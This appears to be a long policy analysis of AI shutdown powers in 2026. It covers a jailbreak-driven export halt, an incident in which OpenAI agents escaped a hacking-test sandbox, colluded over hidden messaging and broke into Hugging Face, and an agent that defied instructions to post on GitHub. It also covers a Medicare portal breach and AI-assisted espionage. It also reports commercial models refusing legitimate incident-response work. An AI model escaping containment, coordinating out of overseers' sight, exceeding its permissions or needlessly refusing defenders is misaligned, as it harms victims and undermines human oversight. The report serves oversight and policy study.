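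When a filter flags a harmless request by mistake, sending it to Opus 4.8 inconveniences the user less than refusing to answer. Letting vetted security teams use a version with fewer filters prevents many of these false positives. Developers can also make filters more precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update in August that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The successor to Fable 5 also stops fewer harmless security requests than Fable 5 did at launch, though Anthropic says the successor's filters still trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

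Switching the whole model off would stop the ten malicious requests that the first filter misses, but it would also stop another 949,050 harmless ones. That is about 95,000 harmless requests for each additional malicious one, so a shutdown makes little sense while the filter works. But if a new jailbreak meant that the filter caught only 10% of malicious requests, a shutdown would stop 900 more of them, along with about 1,050 harmless requests for each. That might be justified for a few days if the malicious requests were dangerous enough.

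Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Developers therefore need to watch for accounts that keep triggering the filter and cut them off. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, although it says this policy hurts its relations with customers.

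### A scale for jailbreak severity

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since been drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposed scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. The level depends on the answers to four questions:

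- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks or targets does it work for?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with the Log4Shell software flaw. A jailbreak that made a model reveal Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have scored highly, but the same result would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

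If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the jailbreak that led to the shutdown would also have been rated CJS-0. It was easy to use and, once the press had described it, easy to discover, but it offered nothing that weaker models didn't. The draft lets evaluators raise a level for other reasons, such as when nobody can fix the underlying problem soon. Moussouris thought the problem in this case couldn't be fixed soon, but she saw that as a reason to leave the model alone.

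The scale would give officials and developers something specific to argue about, a clear improvement on the June order. But because it measures each jailbreak against existing tools, companies whose models all help attackers in the same way could each point to the others and score zero, even though the public is in more danger than before. A regulator would also need to consider the models' combined effect and have someone other than the developer do the scoring, since a company with a popular product has a reason to prefer a low score.

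Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and share new safeguards for independent testing. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research and work towards a voluntary industry standard. For the most severe jailbreaks, it plans to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. Researchers can now report suspected jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing flaws, so anyone in Amazon's position has an obvious place to go first.

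### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without the public comments that helped stop the 2015 draft rule on intrusion software. Just Security notes that the department had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

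Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter cited. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported abilities give that concern some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

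The hardest legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer sends Anthropic a prompt and gets an answer, but the model stays on the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

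The government could argue that access to a model might eventually transfer the technology itself, because foreign laboratories can put huge numbers of questions to the model and train a copy on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether this would be enough. Export rules already exclude the compiled form of a program from the relevant control, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that answers which help someone build a cyberattack could themselves be controlled technology, although the letter named the models rather than particular answers.

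No court has settled these questions. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion dropped its lawsuit after access returned. No ruling prevents the department from sending another developer the same kind of letter.

Export law also fit the problem poorly. The order became a complete shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. If it had been able to, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 and the jailbreak, while a Canadian hospital's security team would have lost access. A law about dangerous AI would more sensibly base access on what people do with a model, or at least on whether anyone has vetted them.

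### A power to halt, with rules

Even people who favour stricter regulation criticised the procedure. Anthropic received no written explanation and had no obvious way to appeal. Kessler confirmed that other government departments did not formally review the order, because the usual process for licence applications doesn't apply to these letters. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, accepted that restrictions on AI exports might sometimes be right but wanted "clear rules and consistent standards". Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

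The lack of published criteria also made it hard to rule out political motives. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company rejected its contract terms, and Anthropic was challenging that decision in court. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. Kahn recounts that a source told Axios officials were annoyed that Anthropic had consulted Moussouris, whom they considered a "radical Democrat". Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and an official said the government had singled out Mythos because no other model was as capable. Both statements may be true, but outsiders cannot check them without a public test that applies to every developer.

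In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar proposal earlier that month, with outside assessments and protection against political favouritism. A company can support such a power in principle more easily than it can accept its use on its own product, but the June order would have failed most of these conditions whichever company received it.

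A statute would have to let officials act quickly, because they can't wait for months of hearings if they believe attackers are using a jailbreak against a power grid. The statute could let them order a halt for a few days, provided they gave the developer written reasons, arranged independent tests and justified any extension to a court. Under those rules, the government might still have paused Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would have had to explain within days why a jailbreak whose results weaker models could match required a worldwide shutdown, and why Mythos 5's vetted users had to lose access too.

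The administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. When Congressman Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, without having received an export order.

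## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion: a halt that came late

On 27 June 2026, the day after OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, a security tool raised an alert about AI agents inside the company's own research systems. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the agents' test. Two weeks later, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards got out of their sandbox and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the tests about a week after the intrusion ended. It could have stopped them at any point, so the case helps in judging whether a law should require only a shutdown capability or also specify when a company must use it.

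### The chances to stop

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working exploits. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work to find the limit of what its models could do. A research model that the company never meant to release was responsible for most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller part. OpenAI published most of the dates below in a technical report on 26 August.

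| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from the start of the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices forbidden messages and internet access | More than six weeks before |
| 27 June | Security alert; on-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required | 14 days before |
| 5 July | Staff take a compromised internal service offline | 6 days before |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | 4 days before |
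| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 5 days after |
| 19 July | New alert; staff begin stopping the tests | 8 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks the tests completely and recognises the link to Hugging Face | 9 days after |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down the research model and its close relatives | 12 days after |
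| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | 14 days after |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down one more version | 18 days after |

On 5 July, OpenAI came closest to preventing the intrusion. Heavy use by agents had crashed an internal service the night before, and the staff who investigated found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. The leaders of the response did not realise that agents had been working together, although one team had seen signs of it in May and on-call staff had seen more in June. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

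Hugging Face detected the intruders itself and removed them. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had leaked. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI did not notice its agent's activity until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it.

The alert that finally led to a halt came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored keys and other secrets, took over one of OpenAI's machines and created an administrator account. One agent also solved its assigned exercise three minutes before staff began stopping the tests.

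Stopping the model took longer than stopping the tests. A version of the model turned up on 29 July, which suggests that OpenAI had no complete list of where it was running. Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different research model, so shutting down only the model that had led the attack on Hugging Face would not have stopped them. These agents regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

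### The damage at Hugging Face

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of one group of machines and downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that the intruder had altered the public models and datasets. That mattered because many other companies build their products on those files.

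Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face still rebuilt around a third of its infrastructure, according to a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, cited in Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*. The agents had scattered code from their test across the company's systems. Staff could not always tell it from code meant to hide an intruder, so they rebuilt any machine they were unsure about.

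OpenAI (2026) found that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face, but it found no evidence of wider damage to those services.

### A missing switch or a missing rule

Throughout these weeks, OpenAI was able to stop its agents. It took the compromised service offline within a day, and on 19 July it began halting the tests within hours. A law that only required a shutdown capability would probably have changed little, though it might have made the later shutdown of the research model quicker and more complete.

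Between 8 and 19 July, OpenAI mainly lacked detection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these hacking tests. The tests also ran without the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. In a later experiment, the company found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and tools. A kill-switch mandate that applied only to released products would not have covered the models in these tests, where it was most needed.

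Officials could not have ordered a halt before Hugging Face reported an intrusion, even if the proposed AI Kill Switch Act had covered models under test. They would not have known which company to send the order to until 20 July.

On 27 June, however, OpenAI's detection was good enough. Staff had the alert, traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but they misjudged how serious this was. A fixed rule could have spared them that judgement, much as a valve in a chemical plant opens at a set pressure. If OpenAI had required a stop whenever an agent acted outside its assigned environment, the test would have ended that day. The same rule would have applied to the internet access the other team noticed in May.

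OpenAI has partly conceded that the halt came late. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff gave the advice they did. An alert about suspicious behaviour is easy to dismiss during a hacking test, because the agents are supposed to hack. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. However, Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore excluded the decision of 27 June, which matters most for the argument about a fixed trigger.

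A rule would have had to halt every test of that kind, not just the one under suspicion, and set conditions for restarting, because the intrusion came from the tests that resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had a halt of sorts on 5 July but ended it too early. The research model had also trained during the weeks when agents could exchange messages, so rebuilding the service did not remove what the model had learned. Before the tests restarted, someone needed to explain the agents' behaviour as well as repair the flaws they had used.

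A fixed trigger would also stop many harmless runs. When OpenAI later searched for similar incidents, it reviewed billions of runs. A trigger that misfired once in every million runs would needlessly stop a thousand in every billion. That is tolerable if each stop ends a single run, which the company can repeat the next day, but not if each one halts all testing for a week. It would make sense to automatically stop only the run that set off the trigger and have a person decide quickly whether to halt the rest.

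The kill switch would have to trigger when the agent goes outside its limits. The task in ExploitGym is to write exploits, so a switch triggered by writing one would stop every successful attempt, and OpenAI could never learn how dangerous its models were.

OpenAI has moved some way towards a fixed rule by requiring a pause after the most severe alerts unless staff can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. In June, the default was to continue. Under the new procedure, a prompt warning on 19 July would have required a pause at about 12:35, before agents had read the stored secrets. It is less clear whether the procedure would have worked on 27 June. The activity was real, so staff could not have called it a false alarm, but they might not have put the alert in the most severe category.

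The company is also building tools to halt all tests of a given type, and a system that would end a test if nobody answers an alert. All of this is OpenAI's own policy, which it can relax once concern about the July intrusion fades. A law could make these measures binding on OpenAI and on competitors that have not yet had such an incident.

After the incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. This somewhat weakens the view that companies will never use a kill switch because stopping would hurt them commercially. But OpenAI made this choice under intense public attention, which it did not face in June.

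A firm limit on effort is another kind of halt, and it works without anyone having to notice a problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those that the agents discussed with one another. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the group. A firm limit would have ended many of these runs. OpenAI had set very generous limits to measure its models' full ability, and a lower limit would have made the test less informative.

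The agents' own restraint was a poor substitute for a halt. Some declined to take part. One stopped after reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems, but resumed when another agent posted "GO". METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, 700 of which joined the attack.

### Safeguards that stopped the defenders

Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. It first gave the work to leading commercial models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". According to Hugging Face's later report, quoted by Forlini, the models "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic had brought Fable 5 back online with its new classifier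 two weeks earlier. Nobody has said whether that classifier or an older safeguard was responsible.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, so the stolen credentials in the log never left its systems. The company finished the analysis in hours and said such work would usually take days. It now advises others to choose and check such a model before they need one.

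The research firm Forrester noted that OpenAI's agents had attacked with reduced safeguards while the defenders had to work with restrictive ones. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards on purpose, for a test it believed was contained. Anthropic's filters could not have detected that the person submitting attack code had just been attacked. Each decision was defensible by itself, but the victim bore the consequences of both.

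Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against" safeguards on commercial models. The refusals do not seem to have prolonged the intrusion, since the company had already contained it and was reconstructing events. But Hugging Face employs specialists who can run a large model at short notice. A hospital or a town council in the same position would probably have had to wait for outside help, possibly while the intruder still had access to its systems.

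Each of these refusals stopped a single request, and a broader halt could have done the defenders much more harm. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it. Officials who wanted to switch off the attacker would have had to guess, or to order several companies to shut down every model capable of such an attack. Shutting them all down would have stopped OpenAI's agents, which were still active, but it would also have taken tools away from every other company dealing with an intrusion that week. If the order had somehow covered copies of open-weight models as well, Hugging Face would have lost the model it fell back on.

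A halt rule therefore needs an exception for people who are responding to an attack. Negotiators reached the same conclusion about export controls on intrusion software in 2017, when they exempted "cyber incident response". This exception should be easier to apply than one for ordinary security research, because a developer can confirm a victim's identity more easily than a stranger's good intentions. A well-known company with an intruder in its systems can call the developer, prove who it is and get temporary access to a less restricted model.

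OpenAI did something like this when it admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders, but only after the two companies had connected their investigations. Vetting would do more good if likely victims could complete it before an attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants to go much further, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Access that broad would be hard to keep from attackers, because they can also claim to be defenders.

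### The agent that posted to GitHub

On 20 July, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face, OpenAI published an account of an earlier escape that it had handled better, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The escape involved an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. The company had given it a public programming contest as an exercise and told it to report its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service. The contest's rules called for results to be posted on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub.

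OpenAI paused internal access to the model after this and similar incidents. It built new tests based on what had gone wrong, trained the model to keep to its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access.

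This is roughly how supporters of a halt would want one to work. Few people were using the model, its activity was being monitored, and the pause lasted until OpenAI had made a change. OpenAI was running its hacking tests without those monitors, so the difference in outcome was due more to where it had monitoring than to the switch.

The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume it after a false alarm. This shortens needless stops, but it leaves the decision to resume to someone who wants the work finished. An independent person would be a better judge of whether to resume when the agent has left its sandbox.

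The pause could not undo the post, which other contestants had read before OpenAI closed it, even though OpenAI acted quickly. Six later record-setting entries cited the model's method. Fortunately, the leak only made the contest more interesting.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government released to parliament. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another agency, then retrieved public and non-public files from the Medicare site.

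On 24 September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that investigators had found no wider intrusion into the agency's network and did not believe the agent had accessed personal information (*Press conference*, 2026). The direct harm was therefore small, as far as anyone knows.

A kill switch could not have helped once the agent had finished, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the intrusion at the time. The company had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after the intrusion, having searched through its past runs. It then waited another 29 days before emailing the Australian government. The email went to an inbox where the public reports security problems, and staff there first saw it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email was sent, three months after the intrusion itself. Albanese complained that OpenAI had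 taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

The Medicare agent was not taking a hacking test, so a mandate that covered only systems built or tested for hacking would not have applied to it. A trigger based on unauthorised entry would have applied, provided the agent was being monitored. OpenAI's delay after 12 August is a separate failure, and a duty to notify victims within days would address it more directly than any halt. The government could then have repaired the site in August. The government would also need to give developers a better address for these notices.

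OpenAI had also been slow to disclose another case. Nolan (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks.

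## Attackers who use AI, and the models no developer can switch off

Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. In most other known attacks that involve AI, people choose the targets and direct the model. A developer can cut these people off if they use a model on its servers, but not if they run an open-weight model on their own hardware.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

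In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

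Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the step from looking for flaws to exploiting them, and decided which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, while its operator needed only two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the next step. The model sometimes made up credentials that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

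The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Many honest customers say the same, and the deception worked until Anthropic detected the sustained activity. At its peak, the campaign made several requests a second, far more than a person could.

Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them, and warning victims and the authorities. It does not say how long each account stayed open or when the campaign began. An account that stayed open for all ten days and ran continuously could have completed 60 or more rounds of work like the one in the example.

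A developer may have reason not to ban the first account immediately, since a ban could alert the group before investigators have found the others. But waiting gives the attackers more time to harm their victims. If a law set a deadline for halting such an attack, it might do better to require a prompt warning to the victims and leave the developer some discretion over when to close each account.

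### Account suspension as a halt

Developers already routinely suspend accounts to halt misuse. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, about two a day. The analysis included only cases with enough detail to study, so the total number of bans is higher.

However, a ban is often too slow to save the first victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. At one software company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another case, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also stole a key that let them use an AI model through someone else's account, and used the model to attack other organisations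 for roughly three weeks. Suspending their access at any point in those weeks would have spared some of the later victims.

The stolen key also shows a limit of vetting customers, because the account belonged to an honest business. Closing the whole account would have punished the victim of the theft, so revoking only the stolen key was the better way to cut off the attacker.

Banned attackers can return with another stolen key or through a reseller. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found groups linked to China using stolen keys to run AI that searched for more keys. Revoking one key does little to stop such a self-sustaining operation unless the developer can recognise the same behaviour on the next account.

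A good record also doesn't prove good intentions. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had infiltrated and extorted. A programme that admitted people based on their past vulnerability reports might have let this person in.

### The reports of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. These attacks use programs that take a goal from an operator, divide it into steps and have AI agents carry them out. Security teams originally used such programs to test their own networks. According to the NCSC, attackers combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC had earlier forecast that most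 threat groups would rely on commercial and open-source models.

The NCSC sees incidents across many sectors, so its judgement carries weight, but "a marked rise" is imprecise. The agency also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Three weeks earlier, officials had acknowledged that experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws AI was uncovering (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The two statements are compatible if attackers are mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster. In that case, a kill switch triggered by the discovery of a zero-day would have missed most of the autumn's attacks.

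Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first half of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate in October was therefore about five times September's.

These figures show a surge in reported breaches, but not its cause. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that AI tools powered many of the attacks, while Xinhua's account does not mention AI. The regulator counts reports, so a single intrusion at a shared supplier could in principle produce many. The count also excludes financial firms, although investigators have tied a particular AI tool to some attacks on financial institutions in Japan.

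That tool is ARTEX, a free program for automated security testing that a Chinese engineer released in the summer of 2026. The FBI discussed it in a November alert and again in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.) The warning describes campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement.

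The FBI did not name the agencies under attack or announce any arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA, the US cyber security agency, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents. It gave no total and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins (The Hacker News, 2026, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government*). The warnings are good evidence that attackers use these tools, but they reveal little about how much damage the tools have added.

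The security firm CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an October campaign against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, according to The Hacker News. The attackers planted malware at nine of them. Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX to attack customers of the software company ConnectWise, in several cases gaining privileged access in under three hours. Without AI, the same people might still have broken into some of these organisations, but probably more slowly and with fewer targets at once.

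### Why nobody can recall a published model

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, it runs without any connection to its developer, who cannot see the requests, close an account or add a classifier. Anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its refusals, or pass it on to others. The developer can stop offering the download, but this does not affect existing copies.

The case of ARTEX suggests what an attempted recall would look like. ARTEX is a program that directs an AI model, rather than a model itself, and it works with almost any model. Its author took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still distributing it in late November. A count of ARTEX control panels visible on the internet found 8,427 between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the author had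 removed the program. Some belonged to researchers and security teams, so this isn't a count of attackers. But withdrawal clearly did not stop ARTEX from spreading.

Another company, ThreatBook, had a similar experience with its own testing tool. *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the company discontinued the free version after attackers abused it, while independent copies stayed available. A large AI model's files are much bigger than either program, which makes them somewhat harder to share, but a determined attacker needs only one copy.

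A legal duty to keep a shutdown capability would therefore have little effect on a model that is already public. The duty would have to apply before release, and if a developer could comply only by keeping the parameters private, it would in effect ban publishing them. That would also deprive defenders of open models, which some use when a commercial model refuses to help, as Hugging Face did in July.

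### How far open models trail

The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX on systems they controlled most often chose Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family. It attributed this to the models' abilities, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails". Attackers evidently find these models good enough to exploit familiar weaknesses, though they may be worse than the best closed models at finding new flaws.

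Lawfare describes an independent evaluation that compared the open-weight model Kimi 2.5, released in late January 2026, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which were at most about two months older. Kimi did about as well on structured security tasks, so an open model had roughly caught up on routine work within about two months. It was still worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the abilities that matter most here.

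All three models are now old, and we can't tell from the comparison how large the gap was in December. Open models have improved since then. In June, the newer Kimi K2.7 was among the models that matched Fable 5's result on the flaws in Amazon's report, though those flaws were a poor test of the strongest models.

The leading models have also improved. On 1 December, the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the exercise contained no deliberately planted flaw, and quotes the NCSC as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The agency advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. If open models catch up within months, halting today's strongest models would delay attackers only until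 then.

### If attackers can switch models

Opponents of a kill switch argue that if developers halt their closed models, attackers will switch to open ones and defenders will lose the most. Evidence from the autumn partly supports them. Most attackers who used ARTEX already seem to have preferred cheap Chinese models, so shutting down Claude or GPT in October would not have affected most of them.

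But defenders can also switch to an open model when a closed one goes offline. They lose little if the open model is nearly as good, and if it is much worse, attackers who relied on the closed model lose a lot too. The argument works only if switching is harder for defenders. It often is, because criminals don't need an organization's approval to use a model. A bank may forbid its staff to use a Chinese model, and a small hospital may have nobody who can run an open model.

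A halt that pushes attackers onto open models can also make their attacks harder to detect. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign, and could warn the victims, because the group had used a model that Anthropic monitored. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, no developer would have been watching. Skilled attackers may already be choosing open models to avoid monitoring. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do, because they may avoid its models for this reason.

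The effect of a halt also depends on who keeps access. Suppose 100 widely used programs each contain one serious flaw. The strongest closed model can find 30 of these flaws, the best open model can find 10 of those 30, and open models will need six months to find the other 20.

| Who can use the closed model | Flaws attackers can find now | Flaws defenders can find now |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30 | 30 |
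| Nobody | 10 | 10 |
| Vetted defenders only | 10 | 30 |

Switching the closed model off for everyone protects 20 programs for six months, but nobody can use the model to repair them, and attackers can find the flaws as soon as open models catch up. If vetted defenders keep access, they have those six months to fix the programs. A complete shutdown is better only if the developer has no narrower way to keep attackers out of the closed model.

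Supporters of a halt can reply that the strongest models matter most, even if attackers rarely use them today. Most organisations could have prevented the autumn's attacks by closing known weaknesses, but that would not protect them from a model that finds new flaws in fully patched software. Keeping that ability away from attackers therefore matters more than today's attacks suggest.

There is some evidence that restrictions on the strongest models work. In the hacking cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none of Fable or Mythos, which it credits to the stronger models' safeguards. But Fable had been public for less than three months by the end of August, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it had detected. The White House reportedly suspected in June that a China-linked group had gained access to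 Mythos.

A delay of a few months can help if defenders use it. PHP's maintainers had about two months to prepare patches for the flaws that AI found in August, which is roughly how far Kimi 2.5 lagged behind the closed models on structured tasks. As with Project Glasswing, large companies would gain more from such a delay than volunteers with a long queue of reports, and organisations that leave old patches uninstalled would gain nothing.

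### Hosting providers

The larger open-weight models need expensive chips, so many attackers rent machines or pay a company to host the model. The use of stolen keys suggests that a good number use hosting companies. A host can close attackers' accounts, as Anthropic does, even if the model's developer is in another country and does nothing. Attackers also rent ordinary servers for the rest of their work. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates ran part of the operation on ten machines from Amazon's cloud service.

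It is harder for a host to know when to act. A company that serves an open model can monitor requests, but one that only rents out machines may see nothing except heavy use of its chips, which an honest research group would also produce. Reading every customer's data to tell attackers from researchers would seriously intrude on privacy. Attackers could also move to a host in a country that does not cooperate, or buy their own hardware. Requiring hosts to act quickly on credible reports would avoid most of the monitoring, although somebody would first have to notice the attack and trace it.

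Blocking can also cut off the wrong people. The FBI published a list of network addresses that attackers had used, but advised organisations to investigate before blocking them, because cloud companies reassign addresses and the next customer may be harmless. A government order to disconnect an address would need the same check and an expiry date.

The FBI recommends another kind of halt, in which organisations set up their systems to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and staff review the decision afterwards. This works against open models as well as closed ones, and it relies on a judgement the organisation can make, which is whether it authorised the activity on its own network. A false alarm may lock out an employee or interrupt a service for an hour, but nobody else loses access to an AI model.

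## The AI Kill Switch Act and the other US bills

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The bill deals with systems that escape control or cause a disaster, so an AI system could find a thousand software flaws and write an exploit for each one without triggering a shutdown.

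### Which companies would need a switch

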